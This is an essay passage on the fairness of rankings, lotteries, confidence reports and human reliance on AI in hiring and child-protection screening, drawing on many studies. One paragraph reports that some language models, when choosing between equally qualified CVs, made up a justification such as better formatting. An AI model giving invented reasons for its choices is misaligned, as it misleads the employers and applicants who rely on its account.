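If two people are almost equally qualified, or two children are in almost equal danger, fairness seems to require almost equal treatment. Ranking them makes that impossible, however good the scores are. It also magnifies small errors, because a tiny change in score can move somebody several places when many people have similar scores. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, seem to have encountered this at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They added signals of sex, age, disability and other characteristics to synthetic CVs for 100 candidates, then ranked the CVs against job descriptions. The changes in score stayed within their tolerance for every signal, but the changes in rank gave borderline results.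 At least one of these concerned the neutral CVs, so the signals were not the whole cause.

A different objection applies when neither of two people is ahead. Suppose three nurses with the required licence apply for a post. Ana also speaks Spanish, Ben also has ten years of experience, and the third nurse has only the licence. Ana and Ben are both better qualified than the third nurse, but it is unclear how they compare with each other. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, build their tests on this kind of partial order. A candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and more must rank higher, and two candidates with identical relevant qualifications must count as equal. These rules don't determine how Ana and Ben should be ranked relative to each other.

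The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to tell such cases from ties. If Ana and Ben were exactly tied, one more small merit, such as a first-aid certificate, would put Ana ahead. If it still seems wrong to call either of them better after she gains it, they were never tied, and their merits are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that a model that compares pairs reliably can also rank the whole pool. It can, but a full ranking has to put either Ana or Ben first, even though both orders obey every rule. Whichever order the software picks, one nurse gets an attention value of 1.00 and the other 0.63. A hiring manager could reasonably give priority to Spanish this year because of who the patients are, but someone's choice of weights has already settled the order, and the manager sees only that Ana is first.

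Hotline reports can differ in the same way. One may describe a toddler with an unexplained bruise, and another a teenager who has not been fed properly for a month. Sorting them by the probability of removal from the home produces a ranking, but a manager who thinks a visit would help the teenager more has no reason to accept that ranking.

A numbered list has no place for a tie, even if the system recognises one. When Castleman and colleagues allowed language models to decline to choose between equally qualified software engineers, GPT-5 declined 98 percent of the time and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 18 percent. Some models that chose a candidate invented a reason, such as better formatting when both CVs were formatted similarly. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But as Castleman and colleagues note, many deployed systems don't allow the model to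 decline, and then a better model doesn't help.

Comparing candidates with one another can also make choices less consistent. If the software scores each CV separately, a new applicant can push Ana and Ben down the list but cannot reverse their order. When people compare options side by side, however, adding a third can change which of the first two they choose, which is known as the *attraction effect*. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, notes that researchers have found this effect in human recruiters and reports a similar bias in language models.

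### Rejections that nobody made

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said that they did not reject applicants without human review. An employer that ranks applicants can truthfully say this and still never look at most of them. If the recruiter fills the vacancy before reaching the person in four-hundredth place, neither the tool nor a human has rejected that person.

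At Jobindex, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. On average, recruiters view about 106 CVs per job and contact 23 people, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). Most of the CVs they don't view are irrelevant to the job, but some are relevant. One employee told Kaya and Bogers in a 2025 interview that after a recruiter finds thirty qualified people at the top, there could be just as many on page two who would miss out because of their position in the ranking. Recruiters also stop earlier in busy periods, because the company tells them to spend less time on each job.

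Several job seekers in those interviews said that fair treatment included a decent rejection with a reason. A person whose file nobody opened cannot get such a rejection, because nobody had a reason for passing them over. How serious this is depends on whether the person applied for the job. It is hard to see how a recruiter wrongs people who are only listed in a database by not scrolling down to them. Someone who spent an evening on an application has a stronger complaint.

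Recruiters sometimes accept software's decisions about applicants with little or no checking. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who use generative AI. One said she did not need to double-check whom her filter removed. Another "almost blindly" advanced the 15 percent of applicants whom a bot had approved. Both could have checked, so they share responsibility for the result. But the organisation's choices matter at least as much, because it sets the recruiters' hours and the length of the list. Jobindex shows 100 recommendations per job because its recruiters view roughly that many CVs, and it instructs them to contact 15 to 25 people.

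### Scarcity and the arbitrary reader

Limited capacity, the obvious defence of ranking, justifies less than a full ranking. No recruiter can read 180,000 CVs, and an agency with ten investigators cannot visit forty families. The agency has to select ten families, but it does not have to decide which of them is fourth or let a one-point difference settle who is tenth and who is eleventh.

Defenders can also reply that people read in an arbitrary order when no machine is involved. A recruiter may read applications in order of arrival or surname, and the twentieth CV still gets a tired reader. An order with some connection to merit is usually an improvement on this.

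A reader who knows that a pile of applications is alphabetical has no reason to think less of the people at the bottom, but a Jobindex recruiter told Kaya and Bogers that recruiters expect the people near the top of a list to be more relevant. Shared software can also repeat the same disadvantage across employers. An applicant at the bottom of one employer's pile may be at the top of the next, but if fifty employers use the same software, the same arbitrary detail can put the same person at the bottom fifty times. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves but become a moral problem when they shut someone out across a whole range of opportunities. This seems right, and it means that an employer can contribute to an unfair result without doing anything unfair by itself.

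### Lotteries and unordered shortlists

If a ranking is arbitrary between near-equals, an organisation could make the arbitrariness explicit by drawing lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for this from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equally strong claims to the only available kidney, fairness requires giving them equal chances of receiving it. If one claim is slightly weaker, Broome finds it implausible that this patient's chance should drop from one half to zero, and he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. If the scores of 0.81 and 0.80 measured the strength of claims, the chances would be 50.3 and 49.7 percent.

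Randomly ordering applicants who are nearly equal makes the list only slightly less useful to the employer. If the software orders the two applicants by coin toss, each has an expected exposure of 0.82, and the list loses about 0.1 percent of its value to the employer. For all six applicants, Singh and Joachims calculate that mixing two rankings can equalise the average exposure of men and women while reducing the list's value by about 0.4 percent. Their method can also keep the order fixed for each employer while varying it between employers, so that no applicant is at the bottom of every list.

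A rule of equal average exposure makes a ranking much less useful when people are not nearly equal in suitability. Singh and Joachims also consider scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the second group. The rule produces the same mixture as before, so roughly every second place goes to somebody unsuitable.

Broome's argument also depends on people having claims, and it is doubtful that a job applicant has a claim to the job rather than to fair consideration. A child in danger does have a claim to protection, but in that case a lottery can lead to deaths. Suppose the agency has one visit left and two families, one with a 16 percent chance that a child is in danger and the other with a 14 percent chance. Over a hundred such days, always visiting the first family would reach 16 endangered children, while tossing a coin would reach 15, and it would be hard to justify the coin toss to the additional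 child it missed. The lottery makes sense only if the tool's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 16 from 14 percent, which is often the case. It then spreads both the help and the burden of being investigated, and it lets the agency see what happens in families that would always have ranked last.

A ranking can also shut out suitable people because the tool has less information about them. Suppose two groups each have ten applicants, five of them suitable. The records on the first group are so complete that its five suitable applicants score 1.0 and the rest score 0. The records on the second group contain nothing useful, so all ten score 0.5. If there are five interviews, they all go to the first group, and the suitable applicants in the second have no chance. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a ranking rule for this problem, modelled on a lottery that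 gives the suitable people in each group the same chance. An employer who uses the rule interviews more unsuitable people than one who picks the highest scores.

A more modest remedy is to select a shortlist and leave it unordered. If the software shuffles the top ten for each reader, everyone on the list has an expected exposure of 0.45, instead of 1.00 for the first and 0.29 for the tenth. The eleventh person may still get no exposure, so a lottery should be used to choose among candidates near the cutoff. People interviewed at Jobindex suggested something similar. A job seeker said that an employer with hundreds of qualified candidates and ten interviews could choose at random, but that an employer with only five such candidates should interview them all. From the interviews, Kaya and Bogers derived the principle that all qualified candidates should have the same probability of being shown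 to recruiters. They leave open who counts as qualified, and most of the disagreement would be about that.

Rejected applicants may resent a draw, but it is more honest to tell them "we could not separate twelve of you and drew lots" than "you came eleventh".

### What people do with a machine's picks

The experimental evidence on hiring mostly concerns recommended candidates, not complete rankings. In the largest experiment on racially biased recommendations so far, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people online a job description and five CVs. Two equally qualified candidates were white, two were all Black, all Asian or all Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. They did this once without help and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, and the analysis covers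 1,526 of these choices. Picking three people meant favouring one racial group. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Probability of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately favouring non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

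Wilson and colleagues based the moderate levels of bias on measurements of real language models, and participants copied bias at these levels almost exactly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

The four qualified candidates were equals, so every participant needed some way to break the tie, and following the machine did not give the imaginary employer a worse hire. No single choice was unreasonable, but the harm appears over many choices, when the tie-breaker always favors the same race. Because the qualified candidates were equals, the experiment also cannot show how far people would follow a recommendation to take a clearly worse candidate. The participants were not recruiters, and some were hardly reading, since they picked the unqualified candidate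 in 345 of the original 2,300 trials. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials.

Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype. The University of Washington suggests that companies could include such tests in training, but this advice is premature because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

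Recruiters on a real platform behaved differently. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the recruiter could check a list of AI recommendations first or go straight to a manual search. Kaya and Bogers divided the likelihood that women in the database were contacted by the likelihood for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and 0.85 when they checked them. It would have been 0.70 if the company had just contacted the AI's top candidates.

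The comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 is too weak to support Kaya and Bogers's conclusion that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. Recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, partly by sector and difficulty, and the ratio compares all women in the database with all men, whatever their occupations. If recruiters skipped the recommendations more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, that alone could produce the difference. The first author also works for Jobindex. The gap between the people the AI recommended and the people recruiters contacted is larger and harder to explain away.

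Their figures also show that women lost out in which CVs appeared on the screen. In manual searches, the ratio was 0.69 for CVs that recruiters viewed and 0.81 for people they contacted, so once a recruiter had seen the CV, a woman was about 18 percent more likely than a man to be contacted. Names, photos and gender were hidden, and the manual search used an ordinary search engine, so recruiters in the "human" condition were also choosing from a machine's list.

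The recruiters in Surati, Bellini and Black's study mostly felt in control. One called herself the deciding factor. Another, who accepted the bot's 15 percent without close review, felt in control because, in her view, she was responsible and the bot only followed her instructions. Yet these recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise the interviews. In one team, nobody noticed that the AI had put an unsuitable item seventh in a scoring guide, and the candidates' rankings were wrong as a result.

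Surati and colleagues relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to tell them, and did not measure whether the AI changed any outcome. But the experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that recruiters have as much control as they feel they have, since people who had a low opinion of the recommendations followed them anyway. A recruiter may well feel in charge because they can overrule the software about any candidate on the screen, but this does not help the applicants further down the list.

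## What a confidence report asks of the person who reads it

The caseworker's screen shows the label "low confidence" beside the score of 16. A recruiter who distrusts a ranking can scroll further down the list, but it is less clear what a caseworker should do with this label. An agency may add the label to be honest about the limits of its software. It also stays in the file, so if the agency closes the report and the child comes to harm, there will be a record that the caseworker was warned.

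### Where the number comes from

Ideally, "low confidence" would mean that the developers had little data on families like this one. Many developers take a shortcut. A *classifier* is software that sorts cases into categories. It computes a probability for each category and predicts the most probable one, and the developers use that probability as the confidence. If the probability of removal is 14 percent, the classifier predicts "no removal" with 86 percent confidence. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, turn the probability p into a measure of uncertainty called *entropy*:

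H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half.

This would produce odd labels in child protection. In Grimon and Mills's county, a score of 15 corresponds to 14 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.58. A score of 20 corresponds to 48 percent, which gives an entropy just below 1, so the families at highest risk would get the "low confidence" labels. The family in Douglas County whose score of 1 struck the team as a sign of missing history would probably get "high confidence", although the software had hardly any records on them.

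The shortcut fails because a probability near one half can mean two different things. The data may contain a thousand similar families, half of whom lost their children, or it may contain no similar families. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*, and more data of the same sort would reduce only the second.

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that a reader needs to know whether software is uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because the patient is unlike those in its data. They surveyed 136 American clinicians about software that would prescribe drugs by itself and pass doubtful cases to a clinician. When the case was ambiguous, 71 percent wanted to see the competing options. When the patient was unlike those in the data, only 37 percent did, and 47 percent wanted the clinical data with no recommendation.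 Techniques exist for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but a single percentage combines them.

### Calibrated, and still hard to use

If the agency's tool is calibrated, a displayed 15 percent is an average over many families. The caseworker has to decide about one family and has also heard the nurse's call, which the software leaves out. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that calibrated probabilities can keep even a rational reader from deciding well in this situation. They were trying to explain why people in experiments sometimes decide better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

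An invented example with 200 families shows how this can happen. The caseworker is either calm or worried after hearing the call, and the software then displays 10 or 15 percent:

| | Caseworker calm | Caseworker worried |
|---|---|---|
| Software displays 10% | 4 of 80 harmed (5%) | 6 of 20 harmed (30%) |
| Software displays 15% | 6 of 50 harmed (12%) | 9 of 50 harmed (18%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of the hundred children it scores at 10 percent come to harm, as do 15 of the hundred it scores at 15 percent. Caseworkers' worry also predicts harm, which comes to 21 percent of the children they worry about and 8 percent of the others. The families at 15 percent have longer files, and reading a long file tends to make caseworkers worry, so their worry adds little to the software's number. But when the file is short, the worry comes from something the nurse said.

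If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 20 percent, and the agency should visit only the 20 families in the top right cell. Under this rule, a worried caseworker should send an investigator when the software displays 10 percent but close the report when it displays 15. Hardly anyone would think of this rule, let alone defend it to a supervisor. A sensible caseworker who is worried will visit both groups or neither. Counting 1 for each needless visit and 4 for each missed child, the total harm is 90 under the best rule, 95 for visiting both groups and 100 for visiting nobody.

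Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy *monotone* if higher confidence, whether the person's or the software's, never turns a decision to act into a decision not to. They regard this as part of being rational. According to their theorem, in infinitely many situations every monotone policy is worse than the best possible policy, even though the software is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk. This can happen even if the software's number is the true probability given everything in its data, because the person knows something not in the data.

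They propose that a confidence report should satisfy a further condition, *human alignment*. With b for the software's number and h for the person's own confidence, perfect alignment requires:

P(harm | b, h) ≤ P(harm | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

If both the software and the person are at least as confident of harm in one group of cases as in another, harm must be at least as common in the first group. The table breaks this rule by 12 points, because one cell is 30 percent when it should be at most 18 percent.

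If alignment is perfect, some monotone policy is optimal. If violations are no larger than α, some monotone policy loses at most a fixed multiple of α compared with the best policy. With the costs used here the multiple is 5.5, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.66 per family for the table. The guarantee is loose, since the actual loss is only 0.025. It also establishes only that a good rule exists, not that the caseworker will find it.

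One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the number separately for each level of the person's own confidence. A worried caseworker would then see 30 percent for the first group and 18 percent for the second, and could simply follow the larger number. But this requires measuring how worried the caseworker is before the software displays anything. Two caseworkers who react differently to the same call would get different numbers for the same family, and the agency would have to explain the difference to the parents.

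### Learning from cards and dots

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested whether alignment matters in practice by recruiting 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence in the guess. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI confidence and could revise the guess. Three groups of about a hundred people had the same AI, but the researchers varied which cards the game revealed to make alignment better or worse. The largest alignment violation was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group and 0.06 in the best.

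Players whose first guess was wrong for the pile were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it if they were in the better-aligned groups. But the groups also saw different cards, so they were wrong about different piles. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it had the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration, using data from another 302 players. This reduced the largest violation to 0.12 and raised the rate of good final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong.

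Alignment may matter more for learning. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure *regret*, the total value a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let |H| be the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes in themselves, and |B| the number of values the software can display. Without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), because the person has to learn about every combination separately. With four levels and a hundred percentages, that is 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best policy is one threshold for each level of the person's own confidence, so the person has only four thresholds to learn. A simple algorithm then keeps regret to the order of √(|H| × T log T), however many values the software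 displays.

Both results assume that the learner always finds out the truth afterwards, whatever they decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives does find out, but a caseworker who closes a report usually doesn't, because no one checks on the child.

People learn to interpret an AI's confidence quickly when they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Participants' accuracy rose from 62 to 86 percent when the confidence was reasonable, and from 55 to 87 percent when it was systematically too high. In another version, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 percent, and 44 percent of participants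 never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other versions. The worried caseworker in the table faces a similar reversal, because a higher number means less danger, but gets no feedback.

### Self-confidence that drifts towards the machine's

So far we have treated a person's own confidence as fixed, with the software adjusted to fit it. But that confidence changed in an experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The 270 participants used details such as occupation and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, stating their own confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4 percent. On their own, participants were right about 64 percent of the time.

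During the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's 80.4 percent (a standardised effect of 0.42), and in the third stage, without the AI, it was still closer than at the start (0.30). Their accuracy did not change. The AI's role made no significant difference, even though one group only watched it decide. Most participants, 201 of 270, were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident.

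No group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice may have contributed to the change, but it does not easily explain why the gap widened again slightly after the AI was removed. The task was also a low-stakes guessing game for people without special training, and professionals may be less easily swayed.

The drift matters because a responsible caseworker has to know when to ask a colleague, and people usually ask when they feel unsure. If that feeling depends on percentages they saw the day before, it is a poor guide to the current case. More confident participants were slightly more accurate at the beginning of the experiment (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no significant correlation in the later stages. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorly calibrated self-confidence also rejected more of its correct advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026)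 reviews similar evidence that people who overestimate their competence tend to ignore helpful advice.

The AI could do only limited damage to people's self-knowledge, though, because their confidence was already a poor guide to their accuracy. Before anyone had seen the AI, the correlation between the two was 0.17, which means that confidence accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in accuracy. The greater danger may be that everyone in an office picks up the same level of certainty from the same tool. Caseworkers who discuss reports as a team can notice a doubtful case because one of them is unsure, and this works less well if they are all equally certain.

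Someone who drifts in this way without noticing is hardly to blame for it. The organisation can do more about it, because it can tell staff how their cases turned out. In the experiment, when participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, their confidence did not move significantly closer to the AI's between the first stage and the last. Li and colleagues also suggest giving overconfident people an AI that expresses lower confidence. This might work, but if the developers lower the number to make the reader less confident rather than to match the evidence, they are deceiving the reader. Multicalibration also gives different readers different numbers, but each number is meant to be accurate for the cases that reader handles.

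### Confident accusations

In some settings, people do not adopt a machine's confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed the answers of 373 people who read statements, some containing lies, about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. A slider showed a fictitious AI's verdict, with positions near either end meaning high confidence, and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. For half of them, the AI was right 89 percent of the time, and for the others, 54 percent.

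When the AI classified a statement as a lie, participants' verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it classified a statement as true, their verdicts were only 5 points closer to "lie". The higher the AI's confidence in an accusation, the further participants moved from it.

The scale itself partly explains that last result, because even people who ignored the AI completely would have deviated most from its most confident verdicts, which sit at the ends of the scale. But this applies equally to both ends, so it cannot explain why people resisted accusations more than acquittals.

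The resistance made the judgments worse. If participants had left the better AI's verdicts unchanged, a randomly chosen true statement would have looked more truthful than a randomly chosen lie 90 percent of the time. Their corrections lowered this to 76 percent. Participants who had this AI still rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, although earlier research has found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance.

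Participants had no reason to give confident verdicts extra weight, because Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, and a very confident accusation was right no more often than a hesitant one. Their mistake was to depart so far from the verdicts of an AI that was right 89 percent of the time.

Caseworkers' reluctance to believe that a parent is hurting a child may have the same source, and it is partly to their credit. Accusing an innocent person is a serious wrong, so it is reasonable to demand strong evidence first. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for acting, which the agency can state and defend, but it is no reason to think the accusation less likely to be true. If caseworkers instead lower their estimate of how likely it is, they in effect raise the agency's threshold without its knowledge.

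### Withholding the doubtful predictions

An organisation can choose to display predictions only when confidence is high, rather than trust people to interpret confidence well. This is called *selective abstention*, and it leaves the doubtful cases to unaided human judgment. The displayed predictions are usually more accurate on average, because confident predictions are more often correct.

The averages can hide differences between groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained standard models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts, then gradually raised the level of confidence required for a model to give a prediction. With sentence pairs, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent for one group but only from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the lowest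 accuracy. With photographs of faces, accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group fell as the model withheld more predictions.

One of their collections suggests why. The model was trained to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It will then confidently miss fluid in patients who have no tube, whose illness doctors may not have noticed yet. Raising the threshold removes low-confidence predictions, some of which were right, and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues got much better results from models they had trained to be about equally accurate for every group, but this requires developers to know who belongs to which group.

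Sargeant and colleagues focus on the people for whom the software gives no prediction. Lenders often have thinner credit records on groups they used to turn away, so predictions about these applicants tend to be less certain. With selective abstention, more of them go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. Two equally creditworthy people then go through different procedures because the lender has less data on one of them. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that abstention would pass this test, since lenders have alternatives that do less harm.

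They prefer *selective friction*, in which the loan officer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and no information is lost. In child protection, an agency that withheld every score with an entropy above 0.9 would hide all those based on probabilities between about 32 and 68 percent. In Grimon and Mills's county this would include the highest score, so caseworkers would lose the tool's help with the families who most needed a visit.

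Friction can also do harm. Suppose the software predicts that a loan applicant will repay, but marks the prediction with a yellow flag. The loan officer may take the flag as permission to refuse. If this happens more often to applicants from one ethnic group, the flag has harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether flags lead to better decisions, and they call for studies of how often people override flagged predictions in different groups. They also cite *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a risk score at sentencing provided it came with five written warnings. They doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical, since judges have little means of evaluating the tool.

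### What the reader can do about a doubt

Whether "low confidence" informs the caseworker or burdens them depends largely on what else they can do. In the earlier example, the family's estimated risk is 16 percent and the threshold for investigating is 20. Suppose "high confidence" means that 16 percent of families like this one come to harm, and no available inquiry could distinguish further between them. "Low confidence" means that the true figure is either 4 or 28 percent, with equal chances. If the caseworker must decide now between closing the report and investigating, the label makes no difference. The average of 4 and 28 is still 16, so closing the report is the better choice under either label.

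Suppose that a phone call to the school would reveal which figure is right. If it is 28 percent, the caseworker should investigate, with an expected loss of 0.72. If it is 4 percent, they should close the report, with an expected loss of 0.16. The average is 0.44, compared with 0.64 for closing the report without calling, so the call is worth 0.20, or a fifth of a needless investigation. With the "high confidence" label, the call would be worth nothing. The label is useful because it shows which families are worth calling about, so it doesn't help a caseworker who has no time to call.

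If such a caseworker closes the report and the child is harmed, the label makes the harm look more foreseeable and the caseworker more careless, even though closing the report was the best decision available with or without the label. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), which is about software components that pass work to one another, says that "Communication shares information; handoff transfers operational responsibility." A confidence report can transfer responsibility to its reader while appearing only to share information.

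Research on people who read confidence reports gives some reason to worry. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also found the low-confidence cases difficult. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When 16 hospital professionals tried a scheduling tool for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a display of uncertainty significantly lowered their confidence in their decisions, which is a benefit only if they then draw up better schedules. Some users of *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that marks doubtful passages in AI-written text, felt that they also had to watch for passages it had missed.

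A more specific warning might help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to an AI's answer in a quiz, but that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. For the hotline, this suggests replacing "low confidence" with something like "no records on this family since 2019, and the nurse's call is not included", so that the caseworker knows what to ask the school.

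LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty. If the case was truly ambiguous, the clinician who made the final choice is mainly responsible for the outcome. If the software lacked data, more of the responsibility falls on the developer, who failed to keep the software within its competence. This second rule seems too simple, because a developer whose software correctly reports that it has no basis for a prediction has done what we should want. If the clinician then has four minutes for an unfamiliar patient, the fault lies with whoever set the schedule.

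The clinicians in the survey also held organisations more responsible than individuals, in all four versions of a story about a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that the software had chosen. They rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. When the clinician in the story had reviewed and approved the prescription, respondents rated that clinician only 0.16 points more responsible if the software had reported low confidence than if it had reported high confidence. Prescribers have a stake in this result, and most came from one hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility if they had too little time to learn about the patient. One respondent wrote that if providers take on the liability, "they should be compensated".

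However, to protect the patient, caseworkers need time to look into the doubtful cases, which extra pay would not give them. The agency decides how many reports each caseworker handles, so it decides whether they can use a confidence report at all. It could check whether they do by comparing how they handle cases with and without the label. If a "low confidence" label doesn't lead to more phone calls or longer discussions, it changes only what is in the file.

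## When the machine and the person agree or conflict

The nurse's call worries the caseworker, and then the screen shows a score of 16. The score agrees with the caseworker's own judgment, so the caseworker feels surer than after the call alone. How much surer they should feel depends on where the two judgments came from.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of reported children come to harm, which makes the odds of harm 1 to 9. Caseworkers worry about 80 percent of the children who will come to harm and 20 percent of those who won't, so a caseworker's worry multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. Suppose a high score does the same. If the caseworker and the software make their mistakes independently, both multiplications apply:

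1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 64 percent

But if the software only repeats what the caseworker already saw, the score adds nothing:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31 percent

Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose the score repeats the caseworker's judgment half the time and is independent otherwise. Both then point to danger for 72 percent of the children who come to harm (halfway between 80 and 64) and 12 percent of the rest (halfway between 20 and 4). Their agreement raises the odds of harm sixfold, which brings the probability to 40 percent. The second judgment adds less than a third as much to the probability as it would if it were fully independent.

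An agency with a threshold of 20 percent would investigate on any of these figures, but the difference matters for more serious steps. If the agency asks a judge to remove a child only when harm is more likely than not, it would ask in this family's case at 64 percent but not at 40.

Treating overlapping judgments as independent counts the same evidence twice. At the hotline, the overlap depends on what worried the caseworker. If it was the household's long file, the true figure is near 31 percent, because the software computed the 16 from much the same file. If it was the hungry child in dirty clothes, which the software's inputs leave out, the figure is closer to 64 percent. The training data can create a less visible overlap, since the caseworker may share the biases of the staff whose past removal decisions were used to train the model.

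A score, a place in a ranking and a confidence report also count as a single piece of evidence if they come from one model. A caseworker who sees a score of 16, third place on the morning's list and "high confidence" has one reason to think the child is in danger, shown in three ways. At best, the confidence report helps the caseworker decide how much weight to give the score.

Combining two judgments can also give too little weight to the evidence behind them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) describes adding a clinician's and an algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the totals, which amounts to averaging them. If the caseworker and the software each arrive at 31 percent, the average is 31 percent, even when they used entirely different evidence and the right answer is 64 percent.

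Agreement between a person and a machine is the weakest evidence of a correct decision when the machine's suggestion caused the agreement. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the effect may differ in size in practice. In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers found 71 percent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 percent when they used an AI that failed to mark those cancers. Where a doctor followed the machine's error,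 the patient's file would show that the two agreed.

### Deferring to the better judge

Suppose the caseworker is worried and the score is a 3. If a low score is as informative as a high one, it divides the odds by 4, which cancels the worry and returns the caseworker's estimate to 10 percent. This holds however often the software repeats caseworkers' judgments, because a score that merely repeated this caseworker's worry would have been high.

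When the person and the machine disagree and one is more reliable, the obvious answer is to go with that one. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue for this by analogy. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all the same ways, the specialist should adopt its verdict for the same reason. They call this an epistemic obligation, meaning an obligation about what to believe, and allow that other considerations can override it.

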